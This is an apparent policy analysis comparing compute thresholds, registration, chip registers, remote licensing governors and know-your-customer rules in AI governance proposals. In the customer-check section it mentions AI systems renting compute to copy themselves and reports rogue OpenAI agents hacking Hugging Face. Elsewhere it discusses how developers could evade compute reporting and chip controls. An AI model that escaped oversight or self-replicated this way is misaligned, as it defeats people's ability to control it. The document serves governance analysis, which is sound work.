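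A system needs only one strong property to leave RT-0, so the capability floor is lower than it looks. A modern chess program beats any human at chess, which makes it strong in intelligence and puts it in RT-1, although the 2023 table used a chess-only system as an example of a harmless one. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* lists an auction-bidding bot, a small language model and the Go program AlphaGo among the least problematic kinds of AI. Each of these also has one of the three properties, so even they could need a safety case before release.

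MuZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and video games without being given the rules. The appendixes cite it as strong in both generality and intelligence, which makes it an RT-2 system. A university that built something similar would have to register before training, then produce a safety case and pay for independent audits before release. It is hard to believe that anyone intended these requirements for a program that plays games. The definitions probably need a minimum level of real-world risk as well as a count of properties.

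### Automatic approval and safe harbours

ControlAI's application licence is meant to catch changes that make an approved model significantly more capable and to approve the rest automatically. The brief doesn't define "significant". If developers have to submit evidence first, rather than judge the gain themselves, a small firm could wait in the same queue as everyone else.

The licence also applies only to products built on a licensed model. A firm could easily avoid it by choosing a base model trained with less compute than the 10^25 FLOP threshold, such as gpt-oss-120B, which took about half that. This gives small firms a reason to prefer models that the regulator has never examined.

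Aguirre's safe harbours from strict liability work through the courts. The Keep the Future Human appendixes define five, and a system needs to meet only one:

- It is small, at least ten times below both compute caps (so at most 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for running it).
- It is weak, meaning roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
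- It is passive, with very little ability to act or carry out long tasks without direct human control, even after modest modification.
- Its developer can guarantee that it is safe and controllable, or show that the expected harm is negligible.

To qualify for the compute safe harbour, a developer has to supply only credible estimates of training compute and maximum running speed. For every other safe harbour, an agency or an auditor accredited by an agency must approve a safety case. A university group with 16 H100s would rely on the compute safe harbour, since it would need about 500 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

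Groups that adapt other people's models may have to report even if they use little compute themselves. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, a fine-tuned model's training compute includes all the compute used to train the original. The same rule applies to a model trained on a larger model's outputs. Suppose the university uses 10^20 FLOP to adapt a downloaded model that took 2 × 10^25 to train. The result is above Aguirre's reporting line, so the university must report it, although it added only 1/200,000 of the original compute. It may not know what figure to report, because some developers don't publish their training compute.

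MIRI, by contrast, counts only the new computation when a model existed before the agreement, so the university's 10^20 FLOP would be exempt. Aguirre's method is better at stopping a company from passing off a large model as a small derivative, but MIRI's burdens people who modify older models less. A drafter could combine the two by requiring the original developer to publish an official compute figure that everyone downstream may cite.

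### What still reaches academics

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that one argument for compute thresholds is that they spare universities and small firms. This is broadly true of duties that begin at 10^25 FLOP. It is less true of MIRI's scheme, partly because its thresholds are lower but mostly because its separate article on research applies at any amount of compute.

That article in the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts work on training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It also covers the design of better AI chips and training across scattered sites. A technical body would sort this research into a controlled class, which governments would monitor, and a banned class. Governments could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish anything in the banned class. A doctoral student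 could therefore break the law by testing a much more efficient way to train language models, even on a single chip.

The agreement allows and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. For academics, the subject of the research matters more than the size of the computer. The rules would hardly affect a chemistry department, but a machine-learning department might have to close some of its projects.

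A university that trains only tiny models can also have duties because of its hardware. Scher and colleagues count every supercomputer as a covered cluster, so a student's short run on the university's supercomputer would need no approval, but the machine would have to be in a monitored facility. Owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. That is fair for most research, though a hospital that keeps patient records on its own premises might find it onerous. ControlAI's hardware threshold is more lenient, but read literally, its compute licence would still cover a university data centre with more than about 100 H100s.

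MIRI's agreement lets the technical body presume approval for certain purposes, such as medical technology, in the monitored band above the floor. The body can also make exceptions to the ban for these purposes. The presumed approval resembles ControlAI's automatic licence, but it depends on the model's purpose, and either the US or China can veto it.

A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) proposes instead to spare small developers by applying frontier rules to companies based on characteristics such as their total annual spending on AI research or compute. A university would then not have to classify each model it trains. California's $500 million revenue test already works similarly for the heavier duties in its law. However, under this approach a small organisation stays exempt no matter how dangerous its model is.

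### Small systems that are dangerous

A model that helps its users design viruses could be far more dangerous than its size suggests. If it took no more compute to train than AlphaFold, it would fall below even the special 10^23-operation threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order. It would also fall below the compute floor in MIRI's proposed agreement, and the agreement's research article would probably not restrict it, because it is an application that doesn't advance general abilities. MIRI designed the agreement to prevent superintelligence and treats protection against misuse as a side benefit, so a government that adopted it would need other laws for biological tools.

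In a note to Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes moving an expert virology system up a tier. A move from RT-1 to RT-2 would add registration before training and independent audits before release. This remedy is sensible, but the essay doesn't list the risky uses or specify who would list them. The remedy also leaves the liability rules unchanged. Because the virology model is narrow and passive, its developer could still claim two safe harbours if it had an approved safety case.

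The second level of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 table has no compute trigger. It covers systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities, such as one that can give instructions for building a bioweapon, but not yet reliably enough to be useful. A developer of any size would have to register such a model before training and submit it to safety audits before release. The timing of registration is a weakness, because a developer may discover the ability only after training a model it had good reason to think exempt.

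ControlAI relies on its four prohibitions, which apply to models of every size. If a developer breaks them, a regulator could revoke its licences, delete the system and bring criminal charges. Three of the prohibitions concern loss of control, which a dangerous virology model needn't involve. Such a model would fall only under the remaining one, which bans systems that have no safety case for their dangerous capabilities. As already described, that rule would leave no exempt tier if it covered every small model. The regulator could apply it only to models that seem dangerous, but someone would have to identify those models first.

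The ban on AI that improves AI could also affect ordinary research. In an online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, a reader argued that this ban would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. The plan's writers answered that it covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than coded by people, and that it leaves most innocuous software untouched. Another reader replied that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI would fit this definition, since optimisation sets the weights of all such models. The objection seems right, because the definition exempts much conventional software but very little of what a machine-learning group does. A group that used a language model to generate training data for a smaller one might be breaking the ban, whatever the scale of its work.

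### Open-weight releases

Exemptions are harder to justify when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and train it further, and the developer can't take it back. Small developers and universities often publish weights so that others can check and reuse their work.

Keep the Future Human gives open-weight models no exemption from the safety criteria. Under the proposal, assessors should assume that users will remove any safeguard they can, and that closed models will spread unless there is a very high assurance of security, so the standard is stricter for all developers, not only open ones. The paper calls for strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public, comparable to those on details of nuclear and explosive technology. It also argues that open models probably do little to spread power, since Microsoft, Apple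 and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives.

The tiers are harder on small open developers than they first appear. The test for strong autonomy includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous, so a downloadable chatbot may count as an agent. The passive safe harbour has a similar condition about modification. Where an RT-1 model needs a safety case, national authorities must approve it wherever people can use the model. A company that sells access can start with one country, but a university that posts weights online has in effect released them in every country, and could need dozens of approvals for a model it could train without approval.

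Scher and colleagues are more permissive about old and small models. People could keep using open-weight models from before the agreement and train them further, without approval up to 10^22 FLOP and with approval up to 10^23. The article on training doesn't restrict the release of a new model below the floor, so a university could publish the weights of its 18-day run. This is consistent with MIRI's view that models of that size are harmless. But a later user could keep training the published model in small steps, and the text is unclear about whether each step counts as a separate run or the compute is added together.

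ControlAI's brief has no separate rule for open weights. Anyone who downloaded a licensed model and built an application on it would presumably need an application licence, and most would qualify for automatic approval. But the regulator would know only about those who applied. Someone could strip out the safeguards on a private machine without applying, and the 16 H100s in the university example are more than enough to do it.

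## Registration and compute reporting

If a training run is too large for the exempt tier, the developer's first duty is to notify an authority. The schemes differ on how early the developer must file and how much the filing must disclose. They also count computation differently, so the same model can require a filing under one scheme but not another.

### Who files what

Aguirre wants developers to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP with a national agency and to report regularly on their computing. In the example rollout in the appendices of *Keep the Future Human*, companies register each run by its estimated compute and report the compute they actually use. At first, they send good-faith estimates every quarter and document how they made them. The standard then rises in stages until every model output carries a cryptographically attested compute total, which the chips sign with a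 secret key so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Companies also estimate each output's energy use and financial cost.

Once an international agency exists, whoever controls the hardware reports to both that agency and the national one. Later, the chips send their figures directly to the international agency. The totals are used to enforce the compute caps.

MIRI's Article IV requires much more. The government, rather than the developer, reports each planned run above 10^22 FLOP to the agreement's technical body. Scher and colleagues describe a report that includes all the training code, all the training data and the estimated total FLOP. The technical body can request more documents, and it can refuse the run if its staff don't get enough access to the data. During training, it can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.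 A government that discovers an unreported run must halt it and report it.

The closest duty in existing law is the EU's. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk, but the extra duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission decides. The provider can't base this argument on promised safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk and not as evidence that there is none. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider.

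| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developer | Government | Provider |
| When | Registration of estimated runs; quarterly reports on use | Before the run | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the line |
| Recipient | National agency, later also an international one | International technical body | European Commission |
| Main contents | Total FLOP and FLOP/s, energy and cost per output | Code, data, FLOP estimate | FLOP to two significant figures, method of estimation |
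| Authority's next step | Checks the totals against the caps | Approves, refuses or asks for changes | Applies the systemic-risk duties |

### Before the run or after it

A report that arrives after training can help an agency regulate the finished model, but it is too late to change how the developer trained the model. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter, so their owner could finish 30 models of 10^25 FLOP between two quarterly reports. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is safer, because the same cluster would need more than nine months to reach it and the agency would probably see three reports first. But a company with a million H100s could reach the cap in 29 days.

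Registration should give the agency earlier notice. The rollout sets no deadline for it, but Aguirre lists it among the requirements for training and applies it to a run's estimated compute, so registration presumably has to happen before the run starts.

The European Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before they begin the main pre-training run, since they have to reserve the computing power in advance anyway. The two-week notification period starts when a provider knows that its model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider that finalized its plans just before training could finish a run of that size in three days on 100,000 H100s, so the notification could arrive after the model had been trained.

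MIRI's proposed agreement requires developers to get approval before starting a training run, and MIRI has published two versions of the procedure. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a run cannot start until the American and Chinese inspectors sign off. In Article IV of the parallel text on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, 30 days without a response counts as approval. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, although governments can appeal against excessive delays. The 30-day rule protects developers from a slow agency, but an understaffed agency would approve runs that nobody had examined if it let the period lapse.

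Even a 30-day wait is long compared with many runs in MIRI's monitored band, which 1,000 H100s could finish in hours or days. Researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next, so waiting that long before each one would slow them down far more than the paperwork would.

A developer may also change its plans after filing, for example by replacing some of the data or extending a run that is going well. MIRI's technical body would approve a set of small modifications in advance and ask developers to report any they make. In the EU, a provider that expects to stay below the threshold must track the model's compute throughout its life and notify the Commission if the total crosses the threshold.

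### What counts as training compute

Aguirre's accounting starts from a single output of a model, such as one answer, and works backwards. The output's "compute causal graph" includes every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. When in doubt, the accountant assumes a computation mattered. The graph covers running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI produced some of the data, the count continues into that AI's training, and it stops only where a person has made a significant change to the input. A model's training compute is all the computation in the graph that went into making the model.

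Under Aguirre's rule, a fine-tuned model inherits the compute of the original. A model can also inherit compute through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the student took 5 × 10^24. If only the student's own training counted, it would be at half the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and its developer would not have to file anything. Under Aguirre's rule, the student's total is 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, three and a half times the threshold, before adding the compute the teacher used to produce the outputs.

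Aguirre's rule is sensible if the filing is meant to indicate what a model can do, because the student gets much of its ability from the teacher. It is less suitable as a record of hardware use, because each student's total includes the teacher's computation again. A company that trained ten such students would have performed 8 × 10^25 FLOP in all, including the teacher's training, but its 11 reports would add up to 3.8 × 10^26. An agency that wanted to compare the reports with the company's chips would need every filing to list new and inherited computation separately.

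The Commission treats the same student model differently. Technology's Legal Edge reported that the Commission counts the teacher model's compute, but the annex to the guidelines lists a teacher's training among the items that a provider can leave out. This may not matter if one company made both models, because the Commission generally regards a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. The teacher's duties could then apply to the student without any need to count compute. That reasoning would not cover a student made by a different company.

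Providers must count the computation used to generate training data that isn't public. If the teacher model has 500 billion parameters, producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 10^12 operations. Generating a trillion tokens of training data would add 10^24 FLOP and bring the student model's total to 6 × 10^24, still below the 10^25 threshold. The student would reach the threshold at five trillion tokens. The Commission also counts data that the developer generates and discards, so a developer that kept one sample in ten would reach the threshold with only half a trillion tokens of usable data.

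MIRI's definitions count the student's training compute and don't mention the teacher's. MIRI would ban both of these models as new runs, but the rule matters for teachers that existed before the agreement. A developer could apparently use an old model's outputs to train a new student with up to 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit for further training of the old model. The technical body could prevent this by leaving distillation off its list of approved techniques.

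### Problems with the counting rules

Read literally, Aguirre's rule covers far more models than it should. The web contains a lot of chatbot-generated text. If a developer trained a small model on web pages, the compute of every large model that generated some of that text would count toward the small model's total, unless a person had changed the text significantly, and the developer would have to report the small model. The Commission avoids this problem by not counting the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data. Aguirre's scheme probably needs the same exception.

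Under Aguirre's rules, compute spent on trial models doesn't count toward registration if a person decided to discard them. Suppose a laboratory trains 40 trial models with 10^24 FLOP each, studies the results, and then trains its product with 8 × 10^24. It has used 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total but doesn't have to register anything. The Commission would reach the same result, because it excludes computation that helps only through what people learn from it. MIRI's definition of a training run is stricter because it includes large-scale searches for the best training settings.

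Aguirre's exception depends on human judgement, so trials would count toward a laboratory's total if an AI system chose between them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems, and it proposes to publish how much of the company's research is done by AI. As laboratories automate their experiments, their totals under Aguirre's rules could soon rise substantially, even if they used no more hardware.

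The schemes also need a common definition of a single operation, because chips run faster when they store numbers less precisely. The Commission counts operations equally at any precision. MIRI uses the higher of that total and its 16-bit equivalent. Aguirre estimates that the reporting line for running models, 10^18 FLOP/s, corresponds to about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A B200 is only that fast with very coarse 4-bit numbers, and reaching the line in the 16-bit format would take more than 400 of them. A company with 200 B200s therefore couldn't tell from Aguirre's line alone whether it had to report.

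Aguirre proposes that a standards body settle these details, starting with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published its own guidelines, but Aguirre considers them less precise and notes that they include less of the compute.

### Reliance on self-reported figures

Any rule for counting compute relies on developers to apply it honestly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers above its threshold to report their current and planned training, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their safety tests. It also required owners of the largest computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. *Keep the Future Human* describes the order as a slightly weaker version of the registration it proposes, mainly because the order's threshold was ten times higher.

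Ansari points out that without an independent way to check such filings, regulators can't confirm that a compute figure is accurate or that the company has disclosed every relevant run. They also can't tell whether the company avoided a threshold by distilling or fine-tuning a model, or by splitting the training between places that report separately.

The EU guidelines also let providers estimate compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold, and still have followed the guidelines.

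The Commission lets providers estimate training compute either from the hardware used or from the size of the model and the amount of data. An authority would learn more by asking for both estimates, because it could check one against the other. For a model with 500 billion parameters and ten trillion training tokens, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company used 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the run should have taken about 43 days. If it reported 20 days, at least one of the figures would be wrong. This check would catch mistakes and careless lies, but a company that invented all its figures could easily make them agree. Detecting that requires evidence from the data centre.

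Estimates by outsiders are a poor substitute for developers' own reports. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind the company's models have typically been too high. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A registration threshold of 10^26, like the one in Biden's order, would therefore have missed most of a leading developer's models that year. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Aguirre's threshold of 10^25 would cover smaller training runs, but it could run into the same problem if methods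 keep improving.

The EU has begun to question what companies tell it. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of information about a training run that a company never reported.

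More complete company records would make it harder to leave out a run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing work in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) and publish how much goes to each purpose. Such a log would include the 40 discarded trials in the example above. Dean and Larsen think that basic logs wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

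That may be precise enough to verify a general slowdown in AI development, which is their aim, but it is too coarse for registering individual runs. In a year, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and 6% of that is enough to train seven unregistered models at 10^25 FLOP each.

In the long term, Aguirre wants the chips themselves to attest the totals. H100s already contain counters for the operations they perform, but Nvidia designed these for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak protection against cheating. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If that is right, an agency that adopted Aguirre's plan today would rely on good-faith estimates into the 2030s.

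### Trade secrets and burden

How strongly a company objects to filing should depend on what it has to disclose. The EU's basic notification contains little more than one number and an explanation of how the provider calculated it. A provider that contests its classification reveals more, because the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, size and training data.

Companies have also published some comparable figures voluntarily. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a chart showing how the prediction error of the company's models had fallen over time, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's chart. Anthropic has published how it divides its computing power between uses. These disclosures make it harder to argue that reporting a compute total confidentially would do serious commercial damage. Aguirre's estimates of the cost of each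 output are more sensitive, since a competitor could use them to work out a company's profit margins.

Aguirre responds to privacy concerns by saying the monitoring could be limited to hardware measurements, with no access to data or models. Outsiders could inspect the monitoring software to confirm that it recorded nothing else. Aguirre still expects objections, and concedes that the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation because governments would have so much control over its use. But Aguirre thinks this is much safer than governments taking over the most powerful AI systems.

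MIRI's inspectors would have to read the training code to check that it uses only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues propose safeguards to protect trade secrets and medical, banking and classified data. Staff of the technical body would see the data only under supervision, the system would log their access, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from the site. These measures would not prevent an inspector from remembering the code. The two versions of the agreement also differ on who receives information about a declared run. In the text on the book's website, the agency shares it only if it finds a violation, while in the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body shares it with the American and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry,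 but they consider the race to superintelligence a greater danger.

Aguirre argues that the administrative burden would be small because only a few large companies would have duties. This is plausible for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, provided that compute from public data isn't counted toward small models' totals. In the EU, a firm that adapts another company's model takes on a provider's obligations only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. Even then, the firm only has to document its changes and the new data it used.

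The argument that few companies would be affected doesn't apply to MIRI's proposal, which requires reporting for training runs that cost about $10,000 or more. A visit from two inspectors could cost more than a $10,000 run, unless they were already stationed at the data centre.

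## Customer checks and licences for data centres

A developer can leave a training run out of its reports, but it still needs chips to do the run, so some schemes also regulate whoever owns the chips. A company that rents out computing power already records how much each customer uses, because it charges by the hour, and regulators can check a developer's reports against those records.

For these duties, a data centre's tier depends on its peak speed in FLOP/s, which the owner can work out from the number and type of chips. The tier isn't based on training compute, because a data centre may host hundreds of jobs and has no single training compute figure. It stays the same whether the chips are training a model, answering users' questions or idle.

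### ControlAI's compute licence

ControlAI's compute licence would require cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s to track their hardware and carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who is using the chips and for what. Reaching this speed takes about 100 H100s, which cost roughly $3 million at mid-2025 prices, so the licence would cover many organisations that never train a frontier model.

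A site of that size would need about eight years to reach the 10^25 FLOP at which ControlAI requires a training licence, so the owner's duties begin long before any single run there could need its own licence. The table compares this site with faster ones, all at 40% utilisation.

| Site | Peak speed | Time to 10^25 FLOP | What starts at this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 10^17 FLOP/s | 8 years | ControlAI's compute licence |
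| 1,000 H100s | 10^18 FLOP/s | 290 days | Aguirre's remote permission |
| 10,000 H100s | 10^19 FLOP/s | 29 days | ControlAI's speed cap |
| 100,000 H100s | 10^20 FLOP/s | 2.9 days | Cluster reporting under Biden's revoked order |

The brief doesn't explain why the trigger is so low. The best reason is probably that developers can spread a training run over several sites. A hundred sites with 100 H100s each could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days if the links between them were fast enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for this kind of training about a hundredfold, with similar results. If licensing started at 10,000 H100s, a developer might be able to do such a run without using a licensed site.

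The trigger will also cover smaller sites as chips improve. By Aguirre's figures, ten Nvidia B200s would reach ControlAI's threshold using 4-bit numbers, but it would take more than 40 using 16-bit numbers. The brief doesn't specify a format. Keep the Future Human acknowledges that faster hardware will push ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips, over a fixed speed limit. A regulator could raise the limit to exempt small owners, but better algorithms would be a reason to lower it.

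Small owners might also have to help pay for the regulator. In the American version of its brief, ControlAI suggests funding the agency through fees on the companies it regulates, as the US Food and Drug Administration does.

### Chip registers and remote permission

ControlAI doesn't describe the hardware tracking it would require. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose two registers. For the first, manufacturers report how many advanced chips they make, the chips' specifications and their sales. The second follows each chip after it leaves the factory. Every chip gets a unique cryptographic identifier, and an international body records its owner, location, declared purpose and transfers. Customs officers could seize undeclared chips, and governments could cut off owners who break the rules from firmware updates. (Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip.)

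Registers of chip locations are much more common in these proposals than customer checks. Koopmanschap and Barten found such registers in seven of the eight proposals they examined, and know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute providers in only two.

A register should work well for new chips, because so few companies make them, but existing chips are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. If 1% of those 3.4 million chips were as fast as H100s and ended up in one hidden cluster, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about nine days.

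A register also doesn't control how registered chips are used, but Aguirre's rule would do so for high-speed clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s. According to the appendices of Keep the Future Human, such a cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive usage data and requests for more computation.

The governor would license a set amount of computation, after which the chips would need a new licence to continue. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP a week. With weekly licences, the governor would have more than 40 chances to stop a run before it reached 10^25 FLOP.

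The governor could also estimate where a chip is by timing its signed replies. A reply within a millisecond would put the chip no more than 150 km away, because light travels only 300 km in that time and the message has to go out and back. The governor could restrict which chips may connect to each other, which would limit the size of clusters.

By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips. For an agreement between rivals, Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several governors. If a licence needed signatures from any two of the United States, China and an international agency, none of them could authorise a cluster or shut it down alone.

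Aguirre argues that current chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version, and points out that Apple can lock stolen devices remotely and Intel can unlock features in data-centre processors. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that a firmware version could be ready within a year. It could work at sites with no internet connection, with each licence delivered on a physical device. But they rate its resistance to tampering as low and warn that users might forge licences. Ansari finds that engineers have hardly examined the hardware mechanisms in such proposals. An early version would probably restrain ordinary companies better than a government determined to cheat.

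Usage data would show how much computation a cluster had done, but even a secure system might not show which model it was for. To make good decisions, the governor would have to compare the data with the register of training runs. If a cluster had performed 10^25 FLOP and nobody had registered a run, its owner might be hiding one, or might be running finished models for customers.

### How a customer check works

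KYC comes from banking, where the law requires banks to identify their clients in order to prevent money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out how to apply it to computing power, an idea that Microsoft had already supported. Their threshold applies to the customer rather than the site. It is the total computation that one customer buys, and they suggest starting at the amount used to train a model like GPT-4. The provider would then:

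1. Identify the company from its proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and tax number, and check these against government registers.
2. Identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The US definition includes anyone who has substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership.
3. Ask what the computing power is for, and investigate anyone to whom the customer will rent it on.
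4. Watch for use that doesn't fit the answer, such as signs of training by a customer that claimed to be running a finished model.
5. Report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions list, unclear funding, or an order much larger than today's leading models need.
6. Keep records of what it supplied or refused, and cut off any customer that reaches the threshold without completing the check.

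Egan and Heim also want the identity check to stop AI systems from renting computing power for their own use, such as making copies of themselves. Rogue OpenAI agents have since hacked Hugging Face, which makes this worry less hypothetical than it was in 2023.

The version by Al Ramiah and colleagues has similar steps but gives no figure for the threshold. Customers would also have to confirm that they comply with safety rules, and providers would have to log all use under a verified identity. Penalties for providers would range from fines to criminal prosecution. Experience in banking suggests that penalties matter. According to Egan and Heim, US banks mostly failed to report large transactions until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, after which reporting rose sharply.

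To apply a threshold, a provider has to convert its billing records into operations. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a customer would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 6.9 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would be about 3.5 million and 5.6 million chip-hours.

A customer with 10,000 H100s would pass the second warning about six days before the threshold. A customer with 100,000 would pass it 14 hours before, which leaves the provider hardly enough time to investigate who owns a company. The provider therefore has to check its largest customers before signing a contract. Egan and Heim expect this to be feasible, because such customers usually negotiate with a sales team and reserve their chips in advance.

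ControlAI's brief has no customer threshold, so read literally, it would require the operator of a site with 101 H100s to check someone who rented one chip for an afternoon. Egan and Heim's scheme would be much cheaper, since only a handful of customers would have come near its threshold in 2023. Cost is a concern. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. A drafter could keep ControlAI's low threshold for registering sites and use a higher one for checking customers.

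### US rules since 2024

The US government has proposed a general know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud providers but has not adopted it. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US export controls. It would require American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and it also covers foreign resellers of American cloud services. Providers would also have to report dealings that could result in a foreign customer training a large AI model useful for malicious hacking, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

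AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The rule was written to implement provisions of two executive orders, and it lost part of its legal basis when one of them, Biden's Order 14110, was revoked.

More recent US measures make customer checks a condition of exporting some chips. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force since 15 January, the US considers applications to sell Nvidia H200s and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The exporter must describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for keeping out prohibited remote users, such as military ones, and list any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs US government approval to pass on model weights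 trained on them to anyone not named in the application.

This rule is the closest of these measures to ControlAI's licence, because a buyer can't get the chips without promising to check its customers. The agency starts with the buyer's own account of its procedures but plans to confirm the relevant parts.

Other proposals have gone less far. In March, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). In June, two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Under a July rule on the United Arab Emirates, recipients of advanced chips are approved one by one (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control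 Status*, 2026).

These measures are meant to keep foreign adversaries from getting computing power. A licensing scheme for frontier AI would have to make American providers check American customers, which none of these measures would do.

### Where customer checks fail

Customers may object that KYC exposes their private data and trade secrets. Egan and Heim reply that the provider needs only information it already has for billing, such as chip-hours and how the customer wants the chips connected, and wouldn't have to look at code or data. This answers much of the privacy objection, but it makes the customer's stated purpose hard to verify, because training a model and running one both take a lot of computing power. Some cloud services also encrypt the work so that the provider can't see it.

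Confidentiality is harder to protect when the provider is a competitor. Microsoft and Google rent out chips and also develop AI, so a start-up might have to tell one of them about its next model. Egan and Heim ask for only a high-level description of the customer's purpose. It would be safer for the customer to send the details to the regulator and give the provider a certificate.

Companies that train on their own chips have no outside customers to check. Egan and Heim suggest that these companies could keep similar records of their internal use, but think the US government would probably need new legal authority to require this. ControlAI's licence also covers internal use, because it applies to the data centre regardless of who uses it.

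A customer can also split its order among providers. If it rents 1,000 H100s from each of ten providers for 29 days, each provider supplies 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of a 10^25 threshold and well below the first warning level, but the customer has bought enough for the whole run. It could also use shell companies to hide the connection between orders placed with a single provider.

Egan and Heim want providers to share information about customers, though US competition law may restrict this. They note that the US authorities have allowed companies to share information about cyber threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. This would catch a company that used the same tax number with every provider. If a customer used shell companies, the providers would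 have to compare beneficial owners instead, and the result would depend on how honestly customers had named them.

Providers outside the agreement are the largest gap. Most cloud providers were American in 2023, so Egan and Heim thought that even a domestic US scheme would reach widely, but they warned that it could drive customers to countries with weaker rules. They proposed an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them. The US could ultimately threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to cooperate, and Aguirre's plan has a similar penalty for countries that don't sign.

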